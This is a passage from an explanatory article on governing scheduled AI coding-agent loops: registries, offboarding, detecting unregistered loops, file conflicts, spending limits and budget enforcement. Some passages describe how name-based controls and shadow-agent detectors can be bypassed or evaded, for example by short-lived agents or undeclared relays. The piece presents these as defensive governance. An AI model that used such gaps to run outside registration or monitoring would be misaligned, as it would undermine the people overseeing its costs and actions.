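The owner's departure is the stage most likely to go wrong, because the platforms handle it inconsistently. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* covers scheduled jobs, which GitHub calls workflows. Where a company's own login system controls its employees' GitHub accounts, a scheduled workflow stops running once the company deactivates the account of the last person associated with it, even if nobody decided to stop the workflow. If the company has only removed that person from one organisation within its GitHub enterprise, the workflow keeps running under the name of someone who has moved elsewhere.

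The firm avoids both outcomes by running its loops under service accounts, which don't belong to any individual. Greyling likewise distinguishes agents with their own service identity from assistants that act as their user. When someone leaves or changes teams, a script searches the registry for that person's name. The deputy becomes the owner immediately and has two weeks to name a new deputy or retire the loop. If both the owner and the deputy have gone, the scheduler pauses the loop.

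AWS recommends checking what depends on an agent before retiring it, then using automated steps to remove its resources, revoke its permissions, update the registry and notify the teams responsible for dependent systems. Only 21 percent of the organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. The firm keeps registry entries for retired loops because old commits still refer to them.

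Changing a loop's state in a registry may not stop the loop. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) tested a registry on AWS in which searches returned only published agents, not drafts or deprecated ones. This prevents other agents from finding a deprecated agent through the registry, and the paper concludes that it makes the lifecycle "operationally enforced". But a loop with a working key and a schedule can keep running without being found. The firm therefore revokes the key before marking the entry as retired.

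### Making registration hard to avoid

Registration works better when it is tied to something every loop needs, because a registry that relies on engineers remembering a rule will miss the loops people built in a hurry. When the platform lead merges a new entry, a script at the firm creates a model key for that loop, grants it the listed repository permissions and adds its job to the scheduler. An unregistered loop gets none of these, and the script withdraws them when an entry expires. The firm also uses Anthropic's company-wide switch to turn off scheduled tasks in personal accounts.

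Port, which sells catalogues for software teams, describes a similar rule for its own agents in *How to build an agent registry*. Nobody can use an agent unless it has an owner, is active and runs on a model that the security team has approved. This is one of the few published cases of a company controlling which agents people can use through its registry, though Port has an obvious interest in publicising it.

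Engineers can still create a scheduled job by adding a workflow file to a repository. A company can restrict GitHub workflows to specified actions (prepackaged steps) and reusable workflows. This blocks the easiest way to add an agent, but a workflow can also run shell commands, including one that installs an agent. The firm therefore requires the platform team to review every change to a workflow file, and it keeps model keys out of the repositories' stored secrets.

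Controls that match names are easier to evade than controls on credentials. GitHub offers a registry of approved tool servers, which connect agents to outside data and services. In its enterprise guidance, GitHub warns that enforcement relies on the server's name, can be bypassed, and does not apply to its cloud agent. It advises companies to treat the registry as a governance signal, not a hard security boundary.

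Strict enforcement can also lead engineers to run loops without registering them. AWS argues that teams will build around the approved route unless it is faster than the workaround. AWS presents this as a framework and gives no measurements, but an engineer who would wait two weeks for approval has a clear incentive to start a loop on a laptop in ten minutes instead. That incentive is the main reason to approve report-only loops automatically.

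### Finding the loops nobody registered

The firm looks for unregistered loops by comparing the registry with three other records. Billing records show which model keys are incurring charges. Audit logs show which agents opened pull requests or changed code. Lists of scheduled jobs, both on GitHub and on the firm's servers, show what will run next. The firm keeps anything without a matching registry entry in the inventory until someone claims it or shuts it down.

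Software can do much of the matching. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly reads activity records from AI systems and compares their sources with the registry. For each unknown source, it creates an entry marked as pending review and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier. It also records every search, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can see when the last search ran.

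GitHub's audit log records whether an agent performed an action, which session the action belonged to and which user was involved. GitHub recommends sending the log to an outside monitoring system and watching for unusual numbers of sessions per user, agents changing workflow files, and attempts to bypass repository rules. Exporting the log matters because the built-in view covers only a short period. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* describes a list of sessions from the last 24 hours, while its guidance for enterprises gives 28 days. Full session transcripts can't be exported.

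Customers can use these controls today, but GitHub's advice on how to use them is a vendor's recommendation. Their coverage is also limited. Claude and Codex agents running on GitHub have separate policies from GitHub's own Copilot agent, so disabling the Copilot agent leaves the others available. Agents in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, are not managed through GitHub.

Suppose the firm's engineers could name eight of its 12 loops from memory. The three comparisons find three more, one through its model key and two through old workflow files. The last loop runs on an engineer's laptop, under a personal subscription, and pushes code with the engineer's credentials. The firm learns of it only because the engineer mentions it, since it appears in none of the firm's bills or job lists and the audit log attributes its commits to a person. Such confusion is not unusual. In the Cloud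 Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 percent of organisations could not clearly tell AI agent activity from human activity.

Searching the laptops themselves helps only up to a point. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for Windows computers and tested it five times on each of 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Simple rules that looked for a program holding a network connection and running commands raised a false alarm for every similar program in the test that was talking to an ordinary service. The detector also identified the remote service and checked the computer for configuration files and traces of past use. It raised no false alarms for those programs and found every agent in most of its runs.

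The detector's main weakness was timing, since a scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have about a 96 percent chance of catching such an agent at least once (1 − (2/3)^8). But a loop that runs for ten minutes at the same time each night may fall between the same two scans every night, and repeating the hourly scans would not catch it. The detector also missed very short-lived agents, agents that reached a model through an undeclared relay, and agents inside the Linux environment that Windows offers to developers. Canale and Soulis tested it on a single workstation, so the exact rates may not hold on other machines.

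A model that runs entirely on an engineer's laptop leaves no bill or outside traffic that would reveal the loop. In such cases, it probably works better to limit what the engineer's credentials can do without review, and to make registration easy enough that people do it voluntarily.

### Keeping two loops out of the same code

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* that 79 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. When they tried merging one pair from each of several hundred repositories, 19.8 percent of pairs from the same coding product conflicted, compared with 41.7 percent of pairs from different products. The second figure comes from only 115 pairs, and the repositories that mix products may differ in other ways. *AgenticFlict* (2026) found that larger pull requests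 by agents are more prone to conflicts.

About a fifth of the conflicting pairs that Xu and colleagues found involved a list of dependencies, the kind of file to which the firm's two loops made opposing changes. Their method would have missed the firm's problem, though, because it detects changes that Git, the version control software, cannot combine. The firm's loops made their changes one after the other, and each merged cleanly.

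A registry can prevent this kind of collision at the approval stage. Before approving a loop's entry, the platform lead compares the files that loop may change with those every other loop may change. If two loops could change the same files, only one gets the right to do so, and the other has to report the changes it needs. The firm has already barred the test-repair loop from changing the dependency list, so it can only flag a library that seems to have broken a test.

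Loops that legitimately share a repository also need coordination while they run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents claimed tasks by writing small lock files into the shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were still frequent, though the agents could usually resolve them. The locks helped little when the work became one large task, compiling the Linux kernel. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, until Carlini found a way to give each agent different files.

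Locks can also fail in more mundane ways. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, held locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor eventually had planning agents create the tasks and separate workers carry them out. Hundreds of workers could then push to one branch with few conflicts.

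These cases suggest that software outside the agents should hold the locks, as the open-source loop tool Ralph does. According to Ralph's *Module loop_lock*, only one primary loop can run in a workspace, and the tool can move a second one into a separate working copy. Ralph's *Parallel loops* still advises users to keep loops to distinct areas of the code, because the copies have to merge eventually.

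An Apache loop script deals with the related problem of repeated work. Before each cycle, it gives the agent a list of open pull requests and unfinished local branches, so that the agent doesn't redo work it has finished but nobody has merged.

The firm's scheduler reads the registry and delays any loop whose files overlap with those of a loop already running. Delaying loops would not by itself have prevented the original conflict, which did not require the two loops to run at the same time. The registry prevents such conflicts by dividing the files between loops, and the scheduler only controls timing.

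### Why registries go stale

The obvious objection is that nobody will keep the registry up to date. Companies have kept lists of servers and software for decades, and engineers have learned not to trust them. AWS lists a registry that nobody updates after launch as an anti-pattern, and Agent Axiom warns that without regular checks against live systems a registry becomes "tidy but partially fictional". Keeping several registries makes this worse, because their entries stop matching.

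The objection is strongest against fields that people fill in by hand and nobody uses. The firm has software fill in as many fields as possible. The scheduler records the last run, and a nightly script compares the listed credentials and permissions with the real ones. AWS similarly recommends tracking when someone last used each agent, so that idle ones come up for review automatically. Because the registry also controls access, people now notice some errors, such as when an expired entry stops an engineer's loop, and the engineer will then correct the entry.

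A person has to review the purpose and owner fields, because software can't determine whether the purpose is still worth pursuing or whether the owner still understands the loop. AWS suggests doing this quarterly. At ten minutes for each of the firm's 12 loops, a review would take two hours. That seems manageable for 40 engineers, but the governance council that AWS proposes for large companies would be excessive.

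A registration target is a poor substitute for the review. AWS suggests a registration rate above 90 percent as one sign that a business unit is ready to govern its own agents. The firm would meet that target with 11 of its 12 loops registered, even if the missing one were the loop on the laptop. Before anyone found that loop, the firm would have reported 100 percent, because it could count only the loops it knew about.

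## Dividing a shared spending limit

Each entry in the firm's registry lists the budget that pays for the loop, but someone still has to decide how large that budget is and who may draw on it. When loops share a spending limit, money that one uses is no longer available to the others. A hard limit blocks further spending once the money is gone, while a soft limit only sends a warning.

Many companies limited their AI spending in 2026, but nearly all the limits that became public are per person. Anyone setting a limit for loops has to work out how much of the experience with per-person limits applies.

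### Estimating what a loop costs

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of runs by the average cost of a run. The invented firm's test-repair loop runs every five minutes, or 8,640 times in 30 days. Suppose 95 percent of runs find no failing test and cost $0.15 each, because the model still has to read its instructions and the latest results. The other 5 percent attempt a repair and cost $2 each:

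(8,208 × $0.15) + (432 × $2) = $1,231 + $864 = $2,095

More than half the money pays for runs that find nothing. An ordinary script could read the test results at almost no cost and start the agent only after a failure, cutting the bill to about $864. The firm writes such a script but budgets for the full $2,095 until a month of bills confirms the saving.

In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Uber breaks its spending down further, into users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. For example, a loop's $2 might go on a repair that takes 40 requests of 50,000 tokens each, at $1 per million tokens. Halving the tokens per request would save as much as halving the price per token.

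Average token use does not show how much runs differ. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, cites a benchmark of very long software tasks on which attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens, with a few using far more. Another study in the review compared five models on equally difficult problems in four programming languages. Token use varied substantially by language, partly because agents kept submitting code that would not compile and revised solutions that already passed. Bhati proposes tracking the ratio of 95th-percentile cost to median cost for similar tasks, but gives no typical value, so a company has to measure its own loops.

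A fault can raise spending far more than ordinary variation does. If the test-repair loop gets stuck on one broken test, every run costs $2 and the loop's daily cost rises from about $70 to $576.

### The limits companies set

Uber's limit is the best documented of those at large companies. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that each employee can spend $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, a limit that a spokesperson confirmed. Spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Uber had used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months, and that it now considers requests to exceed the limit case by case. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend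 $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the median pay package for Uber's US software engineers.

The evidence for Tesla and Apple is weaker. TMTPost's Chinese article *AI限额200美元，马斯克不养Boris* relays a report by The Information that a Tesla memo limited each employee to $200 a week from July 6. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Apple lowered the limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day in October and may go as low as $100 for some teams (republished in Deccan Chronicle as *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending*, 2026). *Apple Cuts Employee AI Budgets, With Further Reductions Planned* (Levytam, 2026) adds that heavier users can get exceptions.

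Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 organisations and found that they were not converging on any one amount. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, a pharmaceutical company $500, and Workday and Stripe about $2,000. A cybersecurity company set soft limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and a manager talked to anyone who went over.

The table applies three of these limits to the firm's test-repair loop. It assumes that the loop runs on its owner's personal allowance, that the owner uses no other AI, and that each is a hard limit.

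| Company | Limit per person | When a healthy loop reaches it | When a stuck loop reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each tool | Day 22 of the month | After about two and a half days |
| Tesla | $200 a week | Day 3 of the week | After about eight hours |
| Apple (some engineers) | $200 a day | Never | After about eight hours, every day |

The period a spending limit covers matters as much as the amount. Apple's limit allows the most over a month, about $6,000 in 30 days, but would stop a stuck loop on the first night. Under Uber's limit, the same loop could run all weekend. Tesla's limit would stop the stuck loop quickly, but it would also stop a healthy loop for more than half of every week.

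### From leaderboards to limits

Some of these companies had recently encouraged the spending they now restrict. Huang and colleagues describe a dashboard, built by a Meta employee, that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users of AI. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. The dashboard came down two days after The Information reported on it. Amazon also closed a leaderboard, and TMTPost quotes an employee who complained that limits on use followed within two weeks.

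Uber had leaderboards too, according to CFi.CN's *优步数月烧完2026 AI预算 CTO称Tokenmaxxing时代结束* (2026). Huang and colleagues blame the best-known cases of overspending on bad incentives and lax oversight, not a shortage of useful work. If that is right, removing a leaderboard may reduce spending substantially before any limit takes effect.

Uber's spending flattened after it introduced its limit. Weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February, while total spending has held steady since April, according to Sina Finance's *尽管使用量激增，优步仍削减人工智能成本* (2026). The spending comparison starts later, so spending may have risen steeply before April. With the same models, the cost per thousand requests fell by almost 34 percent from its April peak.

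The limit was probably only partly responsible for this result. Uber also used benchmarks to choose models, stopped loading unneeded tool descriptions into every session, matched how long prompts stay cached to how long engineers pause, and built a dashboard that flags wasteful sessions. Uber's technology chief told reporters that the company had treated efficiency as an engineering problem instead of a matter of budget control. No published figures separate the effect of the limit from that of the other changes.

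### What each way of dividing the money encourages

A per-person limit is easy to explain and makes someone answerable for each dollar, but it encourages rationing. At the aerospace manufacturer, some heavy users spent their $250 in four days and then had to find ways to save tokens, because at first they could not ask for more. Personal limits also discourage shared loops. If one engineer's allowance pays for the firm's test-repair loop, the loop uses most of that allowance while benefiting 39 colleagues, so the engineer has good reason to turn the loop off.

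Separate limits for each tool give people a reason to switch tools. Someone at Uber who has spent $1,500 on Claude Code can continue in Cursor, whether or not it suits the task. Huang and colleagues also found employees drafting ideas in a Microsoft chatbot that their company did not meter, to save their allowance for Claude or Codex. That may be a good use of a cheap tool, but the company can't tell from separate limits whether total spending has fallen.

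A team or project budget moves spending decisions closer to the people doing the work. One large American airline ties each project's token allowance to the revenue it expects from the project. This method suits a new booking feature better than a loop that updates software libraries, because the loop brings in no revenue and may never end.

Giving each loop its own allowance protects the other loops when one fails. But it also gives owners a reason to inflate their estimates, hold on to money they don't need, or split one loop into two. The registry makes splitting easier to spot, since both loops would list the same purpose and files.

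A shared pool avoids leaving money unused in one allowance while another runs out. A large company quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* was working with Cursor on a pool of extra money for its heaviest users. But one user, or an agent loop running overnight, could use up much of a shared pool. TMTPost relays an account from an entertainment company where a single developer used nearly half of everyone's ChatGPT quota, with no obvious return.

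Snowflake's budgets for its CoWork service come closest to a truly shared limit. A company can set one budget for the whole service. Snowflake periodically checks total spending against that budget and can revoke access when spending exceeds it. This controls the bill, but people who spent very little can lose access along with the person who caused the overspending.

Two other schemes adjust the allowance to the person. Salesforce gives employees who sell to or support its customers a monthly AI token budget of $100 to $1,000, depending on their job, according to Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026). A team that piloted the scheme spent less than its allowance. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, intends to reserve heavy use for its most efficient engineers, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to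 the Most Efficient Engineers*. Cognition's plan depends on a good measure of efficiency, because a poor one would create another leaderboard, on which engineers compete for larger budgets.

### How Databricks split one limit into two

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, seemed an exception to the trend. In June its head of engineering, Nikita Shamgunov, said the company did not cap its engineers' AI budgets, according to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*, but the company's later posts describe a more complicated policy.

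Databricks began by giving every engineer the same monthly limit, according to Agrawal, Cao and colleagues in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached it each month and had to request an increase. The increases were permanent, so an engineer who had made one expensive mistake kept the larger limit. The company concluded that a single limit could not both catch faults within hours and avoid interrupting normal work.

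Databricks now uses a small daily limit for accidents and a high monthly limit for unusually expensive work. At any moment, an engineer can spend up to the lower of two amounts:

- the month's spending so far plus one daily increment
- the monthly maximum

Suppose the increment is $100 and the maximum is $1,000. An engineer who has spent $400 by the morning can reach a total of $500 that day. Near the daily limit, the engineer gets a message with a button to confirm that the spending is intentional. Pressing it adds another $100 without anyone's approval. An engineer who has spent $950 can reach only $1,000, and then needs a manager to raise the maximum for one, three or six months. The highest setting is effectively unlimited.

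Databricks does have spending limits. Shamgunov's remark is accurate only in the sense that no fixed ceiling applies to everyone. *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale*, an August post by Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues, confirms that the company uses spending thresholds, some of which need a manager's approval, and that most such systems can still suspend a user entirely.

A scheduled job can't press the button, so in that respect the button suits loops. But Databricks also has software that automatically raises an engineer's daily limit, at most once a day, when spending approaches it. This spares people needless interruptions, though a loop running under an engineer's name would get the same increase without anyone checking. A company copying the design should therefore exclude loops from automatic increases.

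Agrawal and colleagues say that engineers "stopped rationing" under the new system, but they give no figures for usage or savings, and the dollar amounts in their post are illustrative. They forecast that only a few people will reach the daily limit each month. Databricks sells the software that enforces these limits, a gateway through which all its engineers' model requests pass. Their post is still the most detailed public account of how a company divides spending on coding agents.

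### The case against limits

Wendell and colleagues argue that hard limits are a poor way to manage costs, because cutting off a developer who relies on AI badly damages that person's productivity, and some of the heaviest spenders are also the most productive. Engineers at Atlassian made a similar complaint when the company ended unlimited access. They had rebuilt their work around AI, and some used up their quota in two or three days. But keeping unlimited access would also have been expensive. According to TMTPost, the company's monthly AI spending had risen from about $5 million to more than $15 million in nine months.

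According to Wendell and colleagues, hard limits are often a last resort at Databricks and the companies they consulted, including Stripe, Coinbase, Uber and Ramp. Huang and colleagues found that most of their 50 organisations had a hard cap. The samples differ, since Wendell and colleagues spoke to technology companies that adopted AI early. The two accounts also use "hard" differently. Uber, which appears in both, has a limit that blocks people only until someone approves an exception.

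Exceptions to a default budget can account for most of the spending. Huang and colleagues describe a travel technology company with 1,500 employees and an annual AI bill of just under $10 million. Most employees have a default budget of $200 a month. If all 1,500 spent that much, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Assuming the bill covers only employees' own use, at least 60 percent of it must come from people with larger budgets. The company's decisions about who gets an increase therefore affect the bill more than the default does.

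The data software company dbt Labs supports usage caps, arguing that learning to control costs is part of learning to build agents and that caps enforce this discipline. Large bills don't always reflect ambitious engineering. Accenture found that much of its token use came from ordinary jobs such as turning PDF files into slides, according to TMTPost. Nobody has published a trial comparing similar teams with and without limits, so the size of the productivity loss is unknown.

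The case for hard limits is stronger for loops than for engineers. Most loops can wait until morning without anyone noticing, whereas a blocked engineer loses an afternoon. A soft limit also depends on someone seeing the warning and judging whether the work is worth the money. An engineer can do that, but the person who receives an unattended loop's warning may be asleep.

Wendell and colleagues suggest moving people who reach a spending threshold to a cheaper model rather than stopping them. This is less suitable for an unattended loop because the loop's tier is based on evidence about a particular model, so the firm pauses the loop instead.

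### Dividing the firm's monthly pool

The firm sets a shared limit of $20,000 a month and divides it into three parts.

| Part | Monthly amount | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' own sessions | $10,000 | The platform lead draws on the reserve |
| Twelve loops | $6,250 | Loops pause in an order set in advance |
| Reserve | $3,750 | The head of engineering decides whether to add money |

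The firm first sets the shared limit at $10,000, which allows $250 for each of its 40 engineers. According to Huang and colleagues, $250 is the top of the range that Anthropic's documentation gives for average monthly Claude Code spending per developer. The firm then sets each engineer's personal limit at $750, so the personal limits add up to $30,000, three times the shared limit. This works because most people stay well below their personal limits. A personal limit stops one engineer from running up an unusually large bill, but without the shared limit, the firm could still spend $30,000 in a busy month with every engineer within their personal limit.

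The firm expects the 12 loops to cost $5,000 a month in total and adds 25% for variation. The test-repair loop gets $2,600 a month and a daily limit of $140, twice its average daily spending. If it gets stuck, it spends $24 an hour and reaches the daily limit in about six hours. It then stays paused until its owner has checked it, because a limit that reset at midnight would let it waste another $140 every day. Without its own limit, the stuck loop could use up the month's money for all 12 loops in less than 11 days.

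The order in which loops are paused depends on how much harm a delay would do. Loops that tidy documentation pause first, and the nightly report on library updates pauses last because it may contain an urgent security fix. Keeping that loop running costs only about $90 a month.

Exceptions follow the Databricks pattern. Engineers can clear their own daily warnings, but a person must approve any increase for a loop. The loop's owner states what the extra money is for and when it will stop being needed, and the platform lead can release up to $1,000 from the reserve. The increase expires on the stated date. Outside working hours, the on-call engineer can release $150 once per incident, enough to keep an important loop running until morning.

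The reserve must not refill automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. The agent's account charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, points out that such an arrangement can look like a budget because it has a number attached, but it never stops the agent.

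### Money, risk and attention

A loop can stay within its budget and still be a bad use of money. Suppose the test-repair loop costs $2,095 a month and proposes 210 repairs, of which engineers accept 160. Each proposed repair then costs about $10, and each accepted repair about $13. The script that avoids idle runs would lower the cost of an accepted repair to about $5.

Little data has been published on this measure. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. If every line cost the same to generate, a surviving line would cost about 2.3 times as much as a generated one. Bhati proposes counting only the changes that pass every required check and dividing that number by the full cost of delivery, including review and rework. The paper gives no dollar figures from any company.

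Bhati also argues that money is one of three limited resources that an autonomous task consumes. The others are risk, meaning the harm that a failure could do, and human attention. The paper calls the combination an "agentic autonomy budget" and proposes choosing the plan with the highest value of

*V* − *λC* − *μL* − *νH*

where *V* is the expected value of the changes that pass their checks, *C* is the cost in money and computing, *L* is the expected loss from failures, and *H* is the human attention required. The weights *λ*, *μ* and *ν* express how much the organisation cares about each. Security rules and other fixed requirements still apply whatever the total.

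The formula can favour a plan that costs more to run. Suppose the firm could spend $600 a month on a second agent that checks each repair and catches the 50 that engineers now reject. If each of those takes 15 minutes to review and an engineer's hour costs $100, the firm saves $1,250 of engineers' time. A limit on model spending alone would discourage the change.

Risk is harder to estimate. The nightly dependency loop is among the firm's cheapest, but before the firm put it in a sandbox, a single malicious package could have cost far more than a year of model use. Nobody at the firm can estimate that loss well enough to put it in an equation. Bhati presents the scheme as a proposal to test, reports no experiments, and leaves each organisation to set the weights.

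The firm therefore keeps three separate limits for each loop and does not combine them. The spending allowance limits money, and the autonomy tier limits risk. The third limit covers reviewers' attention, which often runs out before the money does. The test-repair loop, for example, stops proposing repairs when five are waiting for review, however much of its $2,600 is left.

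## Stopping spending at the limit

The firm now has an allowance for each loop, but a number in a policy document has no effect on a running program. A loop keeps spending until software between it and the model blocks the next call, or someone shuts it down.

Alerts do not stop spending. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, which also covers Codex, says that alerts notify people while usage continues. Cursor's *Spend alerts* describes emails sent when spending reaches a threshold. Cursor also lets companies sort staff into billing groups, but a reply in the forum thread *Our company needs to open an enterprise version to obtain more credit* explains that these groups only track spending, and that a group over its budget can keep spending.

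A prepaid balance may not stop a loop either. According to OpenAI's *Managing credits and spend controls in ChatGPT Business*, automatic reload can buy more credit whenever the balance falls below a minimum. Unless the customer sets a monthly maximum, the balance can reload without limit, much like the account behind Branden Jenkins's agent.

Even a limit written into code may do nothing. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) present software for limiting agent loops. When they checked their own work, they found six limits they had declared but not enforced.

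### What overruns have cost

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), the best collection of first-hand accounts, catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from public GitHub issues. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a fault in the feature that condenses long conversations. A user of another tool reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Developers often fixed the faults within a day or two of a report, but users had already paid for the overruns. Khan searched for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across many tools but not how common they are.

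*SPOQ* (2026), which proposes a system for coordinating coding agents, reports a smaller case from its own trials, in which one runaway agent spent about $15 before anyone noticed. The paper estimates that ten or more agents failing in parallel could cost over $100 an hour.

### One model call, step by step

A gateway like the one at Databricks is a natural place to enforce a spending limit because all model calls pass through it. To enforce a shared limit exactly, the gateway has to reserve money before each call. The length of the reply isn't known in advance, so the gateway reserves the highest possible cost and corrects the amount afterwards.

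```
max_cost = input_tokens × input_price + output_cap × output_price

in one indivisible step:
    if spent + reserved + max_cost > limit:
        refuse the call and pause the loop
    reserved = reserved + max_cost

reply = call the model, allowing at most output_cap tokens

if the call never started:     cost = 0
else if the cost is unclear:   cost = max_cost
else:                          cost = real cost

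in one indivisible step:
    reserved = reserved − max_cost
    spent = spent + cost
```

Suppose the test-repair loop sends 40,000 tokens at $1 per million and allows a reply of up to 8,000 tokens at $5 per million. The gateway reserves $0.08. The reply is only 2,000 tokens long, so the call costs $0.05 and the gateway releases the other $0.03.

The first indivisible step matters most because it stops other calls from reading the balance between the check and the reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a research design for running agents, distinguishes a reservation from a simple check, which can reject a call that is too expensive but doesn't set money aside for one within the limit. The design also charges the maximum when a connection fails midway and nobody can tell what the provider will bill. It applies each charge to the agent and everything above it, so one call can count against a run,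 a loop and a shared pool at once.

Reserving too much can block calls that the budget could afford. With Khan's default estimate, the amount reserved averaged 6.2 times the real cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting tokens exactly brought the reserved amount close to the real cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call.

Hidden reasoning, which some models produce before they reply, is a more serious problem. Khan warns that providers bill for reasoning tokens and that the output cap may not cover them, in which case the "highest possible cost" is too low. Anthropic turns extended reasoning on by default in Claude Code, where it can use tens of thousands of tokens per request. Khan therefore recommends limiting reasoning through the provider's settings first and treating the reservation as a second defence.

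Few products document this full procedure. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that looks up past spending before each request and adds the cost after the reply, but it doesn't mention reservations. Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement* describes reservations, but Hadrian's developers call it experimental and warn against using it in production.

### Two ways to overshoot a limit

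The first kind of overshoot comes from agents that check the balance simultaneously. Suppose *n* agents share a limit with *b* dollars left, and each wants to make a call that costs *c*. Without reservations, all of them can read the same balance before any has recorded a cost. If the gateway only checks that some money is left, every call goes ahead, and spending passes the limit by

*nc* − *b*

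When *b* is close to zero, this is almost *n* times *c*. Requiring enough money for one whole call lowers the worst case to (*n* − 1)*c*, because *b* must then be at least *c*.

With 40 agents and $0.08 calls, the firm can overshoot by at most $3.20, which hardly matters. The overshoot grows when software checks spending less often. If it checks only at the start of each $2 run, *c* is $2 and the overshoot can approach $80. OpenAI's limits for Codex can have this problem, since a task that starts under a user's limit may finish over it.

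Khan tested the race by having several agents draw on one budget. Spending passed the limit in all 30 trials with an ordinary shared counter, but never with a lock that let only one agent update the counter at a time. Khan's main proposal is a budget type for the programming language Rust that stops code with this race from compiling, but the locked counter enforced the limit equally well.

A single agent can also exceed its limit if the spending check comes after the call. In LinuxJedi's *When the docs fall short*, a programmer gave Claude Code a budget of $0.01 and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. Claude Code reported that it had exceeded the budget, and the recorded cost was about $0.08.

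The second kind of overshoot comes from delay. If agents spend *r* dollars an hour and enforcement arrives *h* hours late, they overspend by *r* times *h*. Snowflake warns that its CoWork budgets may take up to eight hours to take effect, or two with a faster setting. If the firm's 40 agents each spent $6 an hour under such a budget, they could overspend by

40 × $6 × 8 = $1,920

The faster setting would reduce this to $480. Snowflake suggests an alert at 80 percent of the budget. On the firm's $6,250 for loops, that would leave $1,250, which 40 agents would spend in just over five hours, possibly before Snowflake sent the alert. Without the faster setting, the firm would have to set the cut-off at $4,330 to be sure of staying within $6,250.

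The same formula applies to people. If an alert arrives at midnight and the owner reads it at 8 a.m., *h* is eight hours, however fast the software was.

Most vendors give no figure for their delay. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, which covers its API (the service that programs call directly), says only that a small amount of extra usage can get through. Bitcot_Kaushal reported in *LangSmith continues making OpenAI API calls after OpenAI billing threshold is reached* that calls from one tool continued past a hard limit until the account balance was negative. Another user pointed to the documented delay, but the excerpt is one customer's account and doesn't establish the cause.

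For a firm of this size, delay costs far more than the few dollars lost to simultaneous calls. The firm should shorten the delay first.

### Several limits, one inside another

A single limit can't catch every fault quickly. One bad run uses too little of a monthly pool to trigger its limit, and a limit on each run doesn't restrict the number of runs. The firm gives its test-repair loop five limits.

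| Limit | Setting | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3 per broken test, counted across runs | Retrying a repair that can't work |
| Time per run | 5 minutes | A command that hangs |
| Cost per run | $4 | A very long conversation, or an agent that starts many others |
| Daily cost | $140 | Too many runs, each within its own limits |
| Shared pool | $6,250 a month for all 12 loops | Several loops overspending at once |

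The loop runs up to 288 times a day, so a limit of $4 per run would allow up to $1,152 a day on its own. The daily limit lowers that maximum to $140.

Claude Code users can set a timeout, a budget and a turn limit in one command. Aident's *Claude Code Exceeded USD Budget on Max* gives an example with limits of 600 seconds, $5 and 20 turns. The turn limit is a poor substitute for the budget because turns vary so much in cost. Khan tested several frameworks' turn limits against a cap of about half a cent, and the worst overshoot was 1,395 percent of the cap.

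Attempt limits can also fail when one step can send work back to another. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a chain of steps in which a late failure restarts an earlier step and restores its attempts. If each step has its own allowance of restarts, two steps can keep repairing each other forever while both counters show attempts remaining. The paper proves that a single allowance for the whole chain prevents this, provided two further conditions hold. With *R* restarts in total and *m* attempts for each step, the most that can happen is

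(*R* + 1) × (the sum of *m* over all steps)

Three steps with three attempts each could take up to 27 attempts if the whole sequence restarts twice. The firm's two loops had a similar problem when they kept reversing each other's library upgrades, because each stayed within its own limits every night.

Before each run, the firm's scheduler sets aside $4 from the loop's daily allowance and from the shared pool, so the firm doesn't need a gateway that reserves money for every call. After the run, the scheduler returns whatever wasn't used. If a run crashes without reporting its cost, the scheduler counts the full $4 as spent.

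### Circuit breakers

A budget stops a faulty loop only after the money has been spent. A circuit breaker stops the loop earlier, when the loop fails repeatedly or makes no progress, and keeps it off until someone has looked at it.

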